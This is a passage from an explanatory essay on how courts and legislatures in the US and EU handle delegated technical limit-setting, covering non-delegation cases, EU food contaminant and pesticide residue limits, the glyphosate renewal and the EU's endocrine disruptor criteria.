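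A year later the Court had another chance to revive the non-delegation doctrine, in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services in poor and remote areas, and the agency sets the rate. The challengers argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress had to set a numerical cap on it. The justices upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Congress had told the agency to raise what was "sufficient" to support defined services, and the majority found that this set both a floor and a ceiling. Justice Neil Gorsuch, whom Clarke calls the Court's biggest sceptic of broad delegations, wrote the dissent.

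In the most recent case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three, that a 1977 emergency powers act did not allow the president to impose tariffs (Barbero and Dixon, 2026, *Lessons From Justices' Split On Major Questions Doctrine*). The act let the president "regulate" importation, and the majority found that this did not include a power to tax. The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reason, according to the law firm Venable (2026). Three relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

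Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the non-delegation doctrine protects only core legislative powers and that regulating foreign affairs is not one of them. His reading would shrink the doctrine further. Gorsuch answered that the Constitution lists Congress's powers without marking some as ones it may give away, a point that Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, found persuasive. In *Constitutional Duels in the Court’s Rejection of Trump’s Tariffs*, Dreeben (2026) writes that the justices agree that Congress should lead in some areas but disagree about which. According to a commentary in Lawfare, the case may contain a wider constitutional limit on delegated power.

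The case probably changes little for limit values, because a statute that plainly requires an agency to set a number gives it the clear permission it needs. The doctrine is a greater threat to an agency that claims a large new power under an old law. This could happen if Congress passed no AI statute and a regulator tried to license models under a general consumer protection act.

### What the two systems demand

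Formally, EU law requires more of its legislature, which must define the limits of each delegation and decide the essential elements itself. Congress only has to state a general policy and some boundaries, and words like "sufficient" or "requisite" are enough. EU judges have also enforced their rule more recently, whereas the American rule has not invalidated a federal statute for ninety years.

The remedies differ as well. When an EU court finds that a subordinate rule decides an essential element, it annuls the rule and the basic act survives. An American court that applies the non-delegation doctrine strikes down the part of the statute that granted the power, along with every rule that depends on it. This remedy is drastic, which helps explain why American judges prefer to read a statute narrowly, as Stevens did in his opinion. A narrow reading can leave the court choosing the policy,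 even though it looks more modest.

EU and US law differ much less when the rule is a pollution limit or a test threshold. The General Court accepted the general conditions in the Taxonomy Regulation, and the Supreme Court accepted the phrase "requisite to protect the public health". Neither court required lawmakers to state how many false alarms they would tolerate to avoid one miss.

### Why judges leave numbers alone

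Even when the power to set a number is valid, a challenger can argue that the number is wrong. EU judges apply a light test, which the General Court restated in the Austrian case. Where the Commission has to make complex assessments, judges do not replace its view with their own. They check whether it relied on accurate, reliable and complete evidence that can support its conclusions, and whether it made a manifest error or misused its powers. The challenger must produce enough evidence to make the Commission's assessment implausible, and scientific disagreement alone does not meet that standard. Austria cited three studies suggesting that nuclear and renewable power hinder each other, but the judges held that Austria had not explained how the criteria in the act would cause the harm it feared.

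American courts take a similar approach. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a regulator's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. It added that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

There are good reasons for this. Judges cannot run their own tests, and they see only the evidence the parties present. They cannot easily say that 1 ppm is unlawful and 2 ppm would be lawful. If a court annuls a rule, someone else must replace it, and there may be no limit at all for several years. Workers exposed to benzene waited from 1978 to 1987 for their stricter limit.

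But the reasons for deference apply better to the science than to the values. A toxicologist knows more than a judge about the probability of harm, while it is much less obvious that the Commission knows better than anyone else how much harm people should tolerate. Its claim to decide that rests on the legislature having given it the job. EU courts nevertheless give it wide discretion on both questions, and since a final number combines the two judgments, a challenger can rarely tell which one the court has deferred to.

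Judges tend to stop deferring to a regulator when a specific step in its reasoning fails. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's classification of some powders of titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. The expert committee behind the classification had relied on a study in which rats inhaled the powder. To calculate how much of the rats' lungs the particles filled, the committee used the density of single particles, although the particles clump together and clumps take up more space. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025. EU judges have also annulled test methods that departed from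 what the underlying legislation required the Commission to measure.

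## Contaminant and pesticide limits in food

Courts seldom question a limit value, so the trade-off its drafters made usually stands. EU officials have drafted these values for food since the 1990s, under laws that contain hardly any numbers.

Regulation 315/93, the basic act on contaminants, covers substances that enter food unintentionally through farming, processing, packaging, transport or pollution. It bans food containing an amount "unacceptable from the public health viewpoint", as Jukes explains in *Food Contaminants*, a University of Reading guide to the legislation. Producers must also keep contaminants as low as they reasonably can by following good practices at every stage. The Commission may set maximum levels, the highest legal concentrations in a food, for particular substances. It uses the regulatory procedure with scrutiny, which lets either Parliament or the Council block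 a new level.

An annex to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/915* (2023) now lists these levels food by food for mould toxins, natural plant poisons, metals, dioxins and other contaminants. A trader may not sell a lot that exceeds its level, dilute it with cleaner lots or use chemicals to remove the contaminant.

### How officials arrive at a maximum level

Setting a limit starts with a toxicological reference value. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food, looks for the dose at which people or animals begin to show harm. It then usually divides that dose by a factor that allows for differences between individuals and gaps in the data. The result is a tolerable intake, the amount per kilogram of body weight that someone could eat every week for life without appreciable risk.

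Some contaminants damage DNA, and toxicologists generally assume that no dose of these is entirely safe. For these contaminants, EFSA reports a margin of exposure, the ratio between a dose that causes a small rise in tumours, usually in animals, and the dose people take in. It regards a ratio of 10,000 or more as a low concern. EFSA's scientists set that threshold by combining allowances for uncertainty, so it already includes a decision about how cautious to be.

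The second ingredient is survey data. Member states and companies send EFSA their measurements, and EFSA combines them with records of what people eat. The arithmetic also involves choices about which errors to accept. The regulation's total for the four main aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, counts any result too low for the laboratory to quantify as zero. This favours the seller, whereas the rule for peanuts tested in their shells favours the consumer by assuming that all the contamination is on the part people eat.

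Commission officials then work out a level with national experts. In the preamble to its 2006 regulation, which the 2023 one replaced, the Commission said that levels should be strict but reasonably achievable through good farming, fishing and manufacturing practice. If a contaminant damages DNA, or if people already take in about as much as they can tolerate, the level should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

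### What "reasonably" decides

An invented example shows how much depends on that one word. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 lots of a grain for a mould toxin, measured in micrograms per kilogram (µg/kg). Of these, 800 lots are below 2 and average 1, 150 are between 2 and 5 and average 3, 40 are between 5 and 10 and average 7, and 10 are above 10 and average 20. Suppose also that buyers replace each rejected lot with grain like the lots that passed, and that the people who eat the most grain now take in 115% of the tolerable intake.

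| Candidate maximum level (invented) | Lots rejected | Average exposure avoided | Intake of the heaviest eaters, as a share of the tolerable intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µg/kg | 10 (1%) | 11% | 103% |
| 5 µg/kg | 50 (5%) | 24% | 87% |
| 2 µg/kg | 200 (20%) | 42% | 66% |

Growers could achieve any of the three levels, in the sense that some of their grain meets each one. Tightening the level from 10 to 5 leads to 40 more rejected lots and removes another 13% of the original exposure. Tightening it from 5 to 2 leads to another 150 rejected lots and removes another 18%, so each extra rejected lot reduces exposure by a little over a third as much as in the first step. A regulator who only wants to keep the heaviest eaters within the tolerable intake will choose 5. One who thinks a 5% loss would ruin small growers might choose 10 and advise people to eat less of the grain. One who distrusts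 the tolerable intake because it rests on few studies might choose 2.

If the toxin damages DNA, the last column does not apply, because there is no tolerable intake to compare exposure with. Regulators still have to decide how many more lots to reject for a given reduction in exposure, and toxicology does not answer that question.

The contaminants committee of the Codex Alimentarius, the international food code of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), often accepts a level if it would exclude no more than about 5% of samples from trade. In the example, that convention gives a limit of 5 µg/kg. But the convention is a judgment about how much producers should lose, and it would give a laxer limit for a more contaminated crop. It also ignores which producers lose. The 50 rejected lots would probably come mostly from wet regions, or from farmers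 who cannot afford a dryer.

What is reasonable also changes once growers try to comply. In 2024 the Commission postponed stricter limits on ergot, a poisonous fungus that grows on rye, in one case until July 2028. Most of its new limits on nickel took effect in July 2025. By that December it was already working on raising the limit for pecans from 3.5 to 10 milligrams per kilogram, according to the nut industry body INC's *EU* (2026), and the change needed only the member states' approval. The original limit may have been a mistake, but few people outside the nut trade probably noticed that the Commission was ready to nearly triple it.

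Some of the exceptions have little to do with toxicology. Latvia, Finland and Sweden may let people buy wild Baltic salmon with more dioxins and related pollutants than the rest of the EU allows. They must warn vulnerable groups to eat less of it, keep the fish out of other member states, and report to the Commission every year. The risk therefore falls on people who have been warned and presumably choose to eat the fish.

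Ten member states may also allow the sale of traditionally smoked meat with up to 5 µg/kg of benzo(a)pyrene, a carcinogen in smoke, although the ordinary limit for smoked meat is 2 µg/kg. Producers must follow good smoking practices where possible, but "without losing typical organoleptic characteristics", meaning the usual taste, smell and look. Officials accepted some extra risk of cancer to preserve a traditional food. Most Slovak or Portuguese voters may well want that, but no scientific opinion could establish that they do.

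### Two cadmium limits from the same data

The reference value can also involve such choices, as it does for cadmium, a metal that crops take up from soil and that accumulates in the kidneys over decades. In 2009 EFSA set a tolerable intake of 2.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a week. A year later the FAO and WHO's expert committee on food additives (JECFA) set one of 25 micrograms per kilogram a month. The UK's Committee on Toxicity converts that to about 6 a week, more than twice EFSA's figure.

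Both bodies used the same human studies, which compared levels of cadmium in urine with levels of beta-2-microglobulin, a protein that leaks into urine when the kidneys are damaged. The two bodies' calculations differed in three places.

First, each body had to decide where harm begins. JECFA looked for the point at which the protein starts to rise and put it at 5.24 micrograms of cadmium per gram of creatinine, a waste product that laboratories use to correct for diluted urine. EFSA estimated the cadmium level at which an extra 5% of people would have raised levels of the protein, and used the cautious end of that estimate, 4 micrograms per gram.

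The second difference mattered more. The studies reported group averages, and individuals can have much more or much less cadmium than their group's average. EFSA divided its figure by 3.9 to allow for this, which lowered it to about 1, while JECFA did not divide its figure.

Finally, each body had to work out what lifetime diet would produce its level of urinary cadmium. JECFA's conversion was more cautious, so a fivefold difference in urinary levels became a little over a twofold difference in dietary intake.

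The Commission asked EFSA whether it still supported its limit. EFSA's staff compared its calculation with JECFA's in *Comparison of the Approaches Taken by EFSA and JECFA* (2011). EFSA concluded that how each body had modelled the kidney's response was an important reason for the difference, but it found no error that would have resolved the disagreement. According to the Committee on Toxicity, EFSA kept the lower limit "to ensure a high level of protection of consumers", including children, vegetarians and people in highly contaminated areas.

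That is a reasonable justification, but it comes from legislation, which leaves the level of protection to the Commission and the member states. With cadmium, the agency used it to justify its own estimate of the risk. Heather Douglas predicted this sort of thing in her argument about rat livers, and here it happened publicly, with two expert bodies using the same dataset.

The choice affects who appears to be at risk. When EFSA announced its limit, it said that the average European adult already took in about that much cadmium, and that vegetarians, children, smokers and people in polluted areas could take in up to twice as much. Someone at twice EFSA's limit (5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a week) would still be within JECFA's limit, although EFSA later acknowledged that some groups could exceed both. EFSA thought the risk was very low even for the groups above its limit, but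 still recommended that Europeans as a whole take in less.

The same applies outside Europe. At a later meeting, JECFA reported that children aged 4 to 11 in China took in an average of 24 micrograms of cadmium a month, or 96% of its limit. That average is more than double EFSA's limit, which works out at about 11 micrograms a month. JECFA added that temporarily exceeding its limit may matter less in the young, since cadmium takes 45 to 60 years to reach a steady level in the kidney.

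However, a strict reference value does not translate directly into strict maximum levels. The Commission allows dark chocolate with at least half cocoa solids to contain up to 0.80 milligrams of cadmium per kilogram, and milk chocolate with the least cocoa only 0.10. Most of the cadmium comes from the cocoa, so a bar with more cocoa cannot easily meet the lower limit. Children also eat more milk chocolate. The Commission set both limits in 2014 but delayed them until 2019 to give cocoa growers, many of them on cadmium-rich soils in Latin America, time to adapt.

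### Aflatoxin and the exporters

Aflatoxins form on peanuts, maize, figs and nuts in warm, damp conditions. They damage DNA and cause liver cancer, especially in people with hepatitis B. Regulation 2023/915 allows 4 µg/kg of total aflatoxins in ready-to-eat peanuts and 15 µg/kg in peanuts that still need sorting or treatment. The limit is 10 µg/kg for dried figs and 4 µg/kg for most other ready-to-eat dried fruit. Figs are no safer than raisins at the same concentration, so the higher limit presumably reflects what fig growers can manage and how many figs people eat.

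*Saving Two in a Billion* (2001), a World Bank paper, made the limits famous among economists. Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh used trade between nine African and fifteen European countries from 1989 to 1998, when European countries still had different national limits, to estimate how much a stricter limit reduces imports. They then applied the estimate to the EU's planned common limits for cereals, dried fruit and nuts. They calculated that, compared with the looser international standard, the EU limits would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year and cost African exporters about $670 million a year, or 64% of this trade.

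The EU had about 375 million people at the time, so 1.4 deaths per billion is roughly one death every two years. Taken at face value, the figures imply that Europe gave up about $1.3 billion of African exports for each death it avoided. Few governments would spend close to that much to prevent one road death. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because exporters who lose a European customer can sell part of the crop elsewhere, so they lose less than the full value of the sale.

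Xiong and Beghin's 2012 paper, *Does European Aflatoxin Regulation Hurt Groundnut Exporters from Africa?*, examined African exports of groundnuts (peanuts) before and after the EU harmonised and tightened its aflatoxin limits in 2002. Using several estimation methods, they found that the change had no significant effect. Exports seemed to depend much more on how much African farmers produced.

The later paper is better evidence on groundnuts because it measures the effect of the actual rule, which the earlier paper forecast. It doesn't cover the cereals and dried fruit that made up part of the $670 million, and a statistically insignificant effect can still be real for a particular exporter. But people who quote the $670 million as the known cost of EU food law are quoting a forecast, and it did not come true for groundnuts, the product most people associate with it.

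Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much an exporter's loss should count. African farmers have no vote in the EU committee, and their governments can only complain at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Regulation 315/93 protects the health of people who eat food in the EU and allows for producers' interests through the word "reasonably". It does not mention people in exporting countries who might eat the rejected lots, often in places where hepatitis B makes aflatoxin more dangerous.

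Exporters sometimes get the limits they want. In 2007 EFSA advised that a higher limit for almonds, hazelnuts and pistachios would make little difference to cancer risk. In 2010 the Commission raised the ready-to-eat limit for these nuts from 4 to 10 µg/kg, matching the Codex standard, but left the limit for ready-to-eat peanuts at 4 µg/kg.

### Mineral oil: a limit before the law

The Commission has moved more slowly on mineral oil aromatic hydrocarbons, or MOAH. They get into food from machine lubricants, printing inks and recycled cardboard, and some of them probably damage DNA. In April 2022 the member states' representatives on the EU's standing committee for food agreed on levels above which national authorities should have foods withdrawn: 0.5 milligrams of MOAH per kilogram for dry, low-fat foods, 1 for fattier foods, and 2 for fats and oils.

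Those three figures are roughly the lowest amounts that laboratories could reliably measure in each kind of food. If scientists know of no safe dose, "as low as reasonably achievable" can mean as low as a chemist can detect. The level of protection then depends on the state of laboratory equipment, even though the rule sounds strict.

The committee published its agreement as a statement rather than a regulation, so Parliament could not block it. Commission officials have since discussed draft maximum levels with the member states. Setting the limits by regulation would give them a proper legal basis and let Parliament veto them. As of October 2025, Regulation 2023/915 still contained no maximum levels for MOAH.

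### Bananas and "other legitimate factors"

Pesticide residues have their own basic act, Regulation 396/2005, because farmers use pesticides deliberately. The Commission sets a maximum residue level for each pesticide in each food. If nobody may use a pesticide in the EU, the level normally falls to a default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, which is again about the lowest amount laboratories can reliably detect. An exporter can ask for a higher level, called an import tolerance, by showing that the residue is safe.

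The basic act requires the Commission to take into account the available science, residues from other sources, consumers who eat a lot or are especially vulnerable, decisions to change how farmers use the pesticide, international limits or foreign farming practice, and "other legitimate factors relevant to the matter under consideration". Value choices seem to enter a residue limit through this last item, and the EU General Court's *Delifruit v Commission* (2022) explains what it covers.

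Delifruit, which exports bananas from Ecuador, objected when the European Commission cut the limit for the insecticide chlorpyrifos on bananas from 4 milligrams per kilogram to 0.01. In 2019 the European Food Safety Authority had found signs that chlorpyrifos harms children's brain development and could not rule out genetic damage, so it could not set a safe dose. The Commission ended the approval of chlorpyrifos in January 2020 and adopted the new residue limit that July.

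In between, EFSA published a study it had commissioned from the Josep Carreras Institute on whether chlorpyrifos causes a kind of DNA damage linked to infant leukaemia. The results were fairly reassuring. Delifruit argued that the Commission should have considered the study, either as available science or as one of the "other legitimate factors".

The General Court rejected both arguments. The study covered one of several possible routes to genetic damage and did not deal with brain development, so it did not change the scientific understanding much. Sending it to EFSA for an opinion would also have prolonged the sale of fruit with the higher residues. The judges held that a toxicology study cannot be one of the other factors. They interpreted that phrase using the EU's general food law, under which such factors are societal, economic, traditional, ethical or environmental, or concern how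 feasible controls are. These factors belong to risk management, the stage at which the Commission weighs its policy options, and not to the scientific assessment.

EU law openly allows ethics, tradition and economics to influence a residue limit, and makes the Commission responsible for weighing them. The court did not say how much weight they should have. It repeated only that protecting public health takes precedence over economic considerations, even when traders suffer substantial harm, and that the Commission has broad discretion. Delifruit did not argue that the Commission had struck the wrong balance between banana growers and European children, and under this law that argument would have had little chance of succeeding.

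### Rice: Parliament overrules a safety finding

Tricyclazole protects rice from blast, a fungal disease. The EU has not allowed farmers to use it since 2009, because the manufacturer's data were insufficient for regulators to set a safe dose. After another failed application, the EU cut the residue limit for rice from 1 milligram per kilogram to the default of 0.01. In 2018 the manufacturer Corteva asked for an import tolerance of 0.09 for rice from Brazil and supplied new toxicity data. EFSA concluded that tricyclazole neither damages genes nor causes cancer, and that a limit of 0.09 would be safe for consumers.

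The Commission proposed the higher limit. National officials failed to reach a qualified majority for or against it in May 2023, and in September the Council also failed to reach one, with 16 states in favour, 8 against and 3 abstaining. The Commission could then go ahead unless Parliament objected. Parliament did so in December by 500 votes to 42, with 4 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the proposal for a Council regulation*.

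The European Parliament's reasons were mostly about competition. In its resolution, *Objection to an implementing act* (2023), it complained that EU farmers had to find other ways to fight rice blast while their foreign competitors could keep using tricyclazole. It also mentioned falling EU rice production, a record 1.67 million tonnes of imports, and the "complete lack of reciprocity". Pascal Canfin, who chaired the environment committee, welcomed the vote on social media because the proposal would have meant "unfair competition that was unacceptable for our farmers" (CAP Reform's translation).

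The resolution also cites the precautionary principle and says that the proposal breaks commitments to consumer safety. But the toxicological findings it relies on are from 2008 and 2015, before the new data, and it does not explain why EFSA's later conclusion might be wrong. Safety was therefore a weak part of Parliament's stated case. The argument ends with a demand that imported rice meet the same 0.01 limit "as for the European rice producers".

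In its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution* (2024), the European Commission replied that it saw no reason to withdraw the draft but could not adopt it. It pointed out that residue limits apply equally to domestic and imported rice, that the EU does not grow enough rice for its own needs, and that seven member states had supported their rice farmers with €68.6 million in 2022. It also warned that abandoning the scientific approach exposed the EU to a challenge under its own law or at the WTO.

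Alan Matthews, who wrote the CAP Reform article, doubted that Parliament was entitled to do this. Under this procedure Parliament can object only on limited legal grounds. It stated that the Commission had exceeded its powers and departed from the aim of the law, but did not explain how. Matthews added that unfair competition is not among the criteria for a residue limit. *Delifruit* weakens that point, since economic and societal factors do count as "other legitimate factors". It doesn't support the rest of Parliament's case, because under the law the Commission is to weigh such factors, but they are not a ground for a veto.

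The experts in this case did not impose their values on anyone, since they found a residue safe and an elected chamber blocked it, largely to protect European rice farmers. People who accept all of EFSA's findings could still disagree about that decision. Those who think trade rules should treat foreign and domestic growers alike will regard it as democracy working, while a Brazilian farmer might call it protectionism presented as a health measure.

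In September 2024 Parliament also blocked proposed import limits for the fungicides carbendazim and thiophanate-methyl by 516 votes to 129, with 27 abstentions, as Ingredients Network's *EU Parliament blocks Commission plans to allow banned pesticide presence in foods* (2024) reports. In the same session it rejected limits for a third fungicide, cyproconazole. The Commission seems to have responded to these votes. In 2026 member states backed its proposal to lower the residue limits for some particularly hazardous pesticides, and it planned to adopt the lower limits that July unless Parliament or the Council objected, according to a notice carried by ZHAW, a Swiss university.

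### Glyphosate: a renewal without a majority

The renewal of approval for glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller in the EU, took place at almost the same time. This decision determined whether farmers across the EU could keep using the substance at all, whereas a single residue limit affects one pesticide in one food. Parliament nevertheless had less say over it, because the Commission approves pesticides through implementing acts.

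| | Tricyclazole limit for rice | Glyphosate renewal |
|---|---|---|
| First vote by national officials | May 2023: no qualified majority | October 2023: 18 for, 3 against, 6 abstaining |
| Second vote by member states | September 2023, Council: 16 for, 8 against, 3 abstaining | November 2023, appeal committee: no qualified majority |
| Parliament | Plenary objected, 500 to 42 | Environment committee rejected an objection, 40 to 38 |
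| Result | Limit stayed at 0.01 | Commission renewed for ten years |

In October the 18 states in favour made up two-thirds of the member states but only about 55% of the EU's population, short of the 65% they needed. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against. Germany, France, Belgium, Bulgaria, Malta and the Netherlands abstained, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU glyphosate reauthorization faces roadblock as key countries abstain from vote*. The campaign site GMWatch's *I very much regret this* (2023) reports that the only change in the appeal committee was that Italy also abstained, which would make the count 17 to 3 with 7 abstentions.

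These countries did not all abstain for the same reason. France, for example, wanted a seven-year renewal. But an abstention has the effect of a vote against when the Commission needs a qualified majority in favour, and of a vote in favour when opponents need a majority to stop the Commission.

The Commission said in its *Commission Daily News* (2023) that it was "obliged to adopt a decision" before glyphosate's existing approval ran out on 15 December. It had to make a decision, but under the rules it only *may*, not must, adopt a draft on which the appeal committee has no opinion. When journalists asked whether it could still shorten the 10-year period, one spokesman called an amendment "legally possible" and another said there was no longer time before the deadline, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years* (2023). Time was short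 partly because the Commission had taken the text to the appeal committee without changing it.

Parliament never voted in plenary on the 2023 renewal of glyphosate, although CAP Reform wrote that Parliament had strongly opposed it. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Environment Committee does not oppose proposed 10-year renewal of glyphosate* reports that the Greens, the Left and the Social Democrats lodged an objection in the environment committee, which narrowly rejected it, with 6 members abstaining. The other political groups did not support taking an objection to the plenary, so it is wrong to say that the Commission pushed the renewal through against Parliament's will.

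That description fits 2017 better, though even then Parliament had some influence. After Parliament's non-binding objection, the Commission, which badly wanted the member states' support, amended its proposal twice and cut the renewal from ten years to five. Three states that had abstained because they wanted a longer approval then changed sides "in a spirit of compromise", according to the European Commission (2017). The final vote was 18 states to 9, with the 18 representing 65.71% of the population, just enough to pass. Germany was one of the states that switched. Its agriculture minister had ordered the vote in favour over the environment minister's objections, and Chancellor Merkel publicly rebuked him.

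Much of the public argument was scientific. The WHO's cancer research agency has classed glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen since 2015, while EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency have not found that it causes cancer. Governments could not settle that disagreement by voting, but they could have decided how much doubt to tolerate, how to weigh farmers' costs against it, and how soon to review glyphosate again. The choice between five, seven and ten years concerned that last question, which received far less attention in 2023 than whether glyphosate was safe.

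Six environmental groups, including PAN Europe, have since asked the Commission to review the renewal, found its answer unsatisfactory, and sued (PAN Europe, *Next step*). They will face the same light standard of review under which Delifruit lost, and they have the harder task of showing that two EU agencies were wrong. Access to the file may help such challengers. *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the General Court ruled that the Commission should have given ClientEarth documents on pesticide approvals that it had refused to release in 2021.

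## Defining endocrine disruptors

The glyphosate renewal concerned one weedkiller, whereas the EU legislature banned endocrine-disrupting pesticides as a class and told the Commission to define that class.

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that interfere with the hormone systems of people or animals. Hormones regulate growth, metabolism and reproduction, so a chemical that mimics or blocks one can lead to infertility, abnormal development or certain cancers. In 2002 a World Health Organization programme defined an endocrine disruptor as a substance from outside the body that alters how the hormone system works and, as a result, harms an organism, its offspring or a population.

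This definition largely determines which products leave the market, because two basic acts rely on it. Regulation 1107/2009 covers crop pesticides, and Regulation 528/2012 covers biocides, such as disinfectants, insect repellents and anti-fouling paint for ships. Under both, the Commission must in principle refuse to approve an active substance that disrupts hormones, and companies may not sell products that contain an unapproved substance. For crop pesticides, the residue limit in food also falls to the default level, which affects imports.

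Lawmakers thought it was too early to define endocrine disruptors themselves, according to *Defining criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors* (2016), an impact assessment by European Commission staff. They gave the Commission until December 2013 to do so. In the meantime, regulators had to use interim criteria, which depended on whether a substance was suspected of causing cancer or harming reproduction, not on how it acted on hormones.

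### Banning on hazard or on risk

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will do so at people's actual exposure. For example, a hypothetical fungicide might disrupt hormones in rats at a daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while people who eat treated fruit take in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, 50,000 times less. A regulator who decides based on risk would probably approve the fungicide, perhaps with limits on its use, while one who decides based on hazard would refuse it because it can disrupt hormones.

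The pesticide law bans endocrine disruptors mainly on the basis of hazard. The Commission can make an exception if exposure is negligible, or if farmers need the substance against a serious danger to plant health. The biocide law is looser. For professional uses, it allows an exception if the *risk* is negligible, if the substance is needed against a serious danger to health or the environment, or if a ban would harm society disproportionately.

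A substance that falls outside the definition still has to pass an ordinary risk assessment, so missing an endocrine disruptor is less serious than it might seem. Regulators had already taken DDT, lindane and atrazine off the market without any criteria for endocrine disruptors. The hazard ban adds protection where a risk assessment might fail, for instance because people are exposed to more than officials estimated or because no dose is safe. Lawmakers had decided that missing a disruptor was so much worse than banning a harmless pesticide that a ban should not require proof of dangerous exposure.

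### The missed deadline

The Commission had draft criteria by 2013, but critics said in the summer of that year that they had no basis in science and would disturb the internal market. The Commission missed the deadline. In February 2014 it told Sweden, which had complained, that it intended to conduct an impact assessment and a public consultation. Sweden sued in July. Parliament, the Council, Denmark, Finland, France and the Netherlands joined the case on Sweden's side, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016).

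The General Court of the European Union ruled for Sweden on 16 December 2015. It found that the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to adopt criteria for biocides by the deadline (*Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission*, 2015). The law did not require an impact assessment, and even a compulsory one would not have excused the delay. The court added that the legislature had already balanced the internal market against health and the environment, and that the Commission could not revisit that balance.

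The judges were deciding whether a deadline was binding, and they had no criteria to review. But they also wrote that the Commission must specify the criteria objectively, from scientific data on the hormone system, and leave economic considerations aside. People often cite the case for this broader principle. In *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, Roger (2017) suggested that the court might have to intervene again.

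### Four possible definitions

The Commission finished its impact assessment anyway and published it with draft criteria for both laws on 15 June 2016. Staff compared four definitions. A contractor estimated how many substances each would cover by screening 324 active substances used in crop pesticides (the main report gives 347), using only existing data. The counts below, from the European Commission's *Chemical substances used in PPP or BP, identified as endocrine disruptors* (2016), leave out substances that the pesticide law already bars because they cause cancer or harm reproduction.

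| Definition | Pesticide substances caught | Errors it tends to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Interim criteria | 42 | Many false alarms and many misses |
| WHO definition | 26 | False alarms, if a substance does harm only at unrealistic doses |
| WHO definition plus categories for weaker evidence | 26, with others listed as "suspected" or "endocrine active" | The same bans, but more suspicion of harmless substances |
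| WHO definition plus a potency cut-off | 11 | Misses, if weak disruptors do harm at low doses |

Only five substances met both the interim criteria and the WHO definition. Staff counted 37 false positives and 21 false negatives for the interim criteria, a count that treats the WHO definition as correct. According to a summary by the Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, the contractor's final report put the share of substances caught at 14.7% under the interim criteria, 9.2% under the WHO definition and 4.3% with the potency cut-off.

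The graded categories would have copied EU rules on carcinogens, which separate known, presumed and suspected cases. Health and environmental groups wanted a "suspected" category because many chemicals have never been properly tested for hormone effects. Industry feared that a list of suspected disruptors would work as a blacklist, even though neither basic act attached any consequence to being listed.

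The less of a substance it takes to cause an effect, the more potent it is. The potency cut-off in the impact assessment came from EU rules on classifying chemicals, which set it at about 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in a 90-day rat study. The invented fungicide, which harms rats at 50 milligrams, would therefore not be banned under this cut-off. In the screening, the cut-off exempted 15 of the 26 substances that met the WHO definition, including the common weedkiller 2,4-D and the fungicide tebuconazole.

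Scientists were divided, largely by discipline, over whether the definition should include potency. Most toxicologists, along with industry and non-EU governments, wanted it included because they thought endocrine disruptors have safe doses like other chemicals. Most endocrinologists thought a hormone-like chemical might do harm at low doses even where higher doses seemed harmless, so a cut-off based on dose could miss it. A review for EFSA screened more than 10,000 potentially relevant studies, selected 142 and found limited or weak evidence for such patterns in most of the animal data. This supported the toxicologists' view, although the review did not examine whether the patterns mattered for health.

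In April 2016, twenty scientists met in Berlin and agreed that potency is irrelevant to whether a substance is an endocrine disruptor but important for how dangerous it is. Their agreement mostly settled the definition but left open whether a weak disruptor should be banned. People who wanted a potency cut-off were really objecting to the legislature's decision to ban substances based on hazard.

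Staff couldn't reliably estimate the health benefits or the costs to farmers, so they scored each definition against a list of weighted criteria. They scored the effect on hormone-related disease under two assumptions. The first was that every approved pesticide has already passed a risk assessment, so the number a definition covers doesn't affect health. The second was that any exposure to an endocrine disruptor is harmful, so a definition that covers more pesticides protects people better. Staff had no data directly linking any of the screened substances to disease, so the score depended on which assumption the reader accepted. The assessment recommended none of the four definitions.

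The Commission chose the WHO definition and did not add a potency cut-off or graded categories. A substance counts as an endocrine disruptor if it causes an adverse effect by altering the hormone system. Assessors weigh all relevant studies together and may infer that the hormonal change causes the effect if that link is biologically plausible. A substance that causes such an effect in animals counts as dangerous to people unless evidence shows that the effect is irrelevant to humans.

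### The veto of October 2017

The pesticide criteria went through the regulatory procedure with scrutiny. In February 2017 only eleven member states were ready to support the draft, according to the Food Packaging Forum. By then the Commission had added an exemption for pesticides designed to attack the hormone systems of pests. Some insecticides kill insects by preventing them from moulting. When deciding whether such a product was an endocrine disruptor for wildlife, assessors would ignore its harm to other species in the same phylum as the pest, which for an insecticide include bees, spiders and crabs.

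On 4 July the committee of national officials approved the draft by 21 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *EU member states adopt EDC criteria*. The Czech Republic, Denmark and Sweden voted against. France voted in favour after the Commission promised to work on a strategy for hormone disruptors in toys, cosmetics and food packaging. The Council decided in September not to object.

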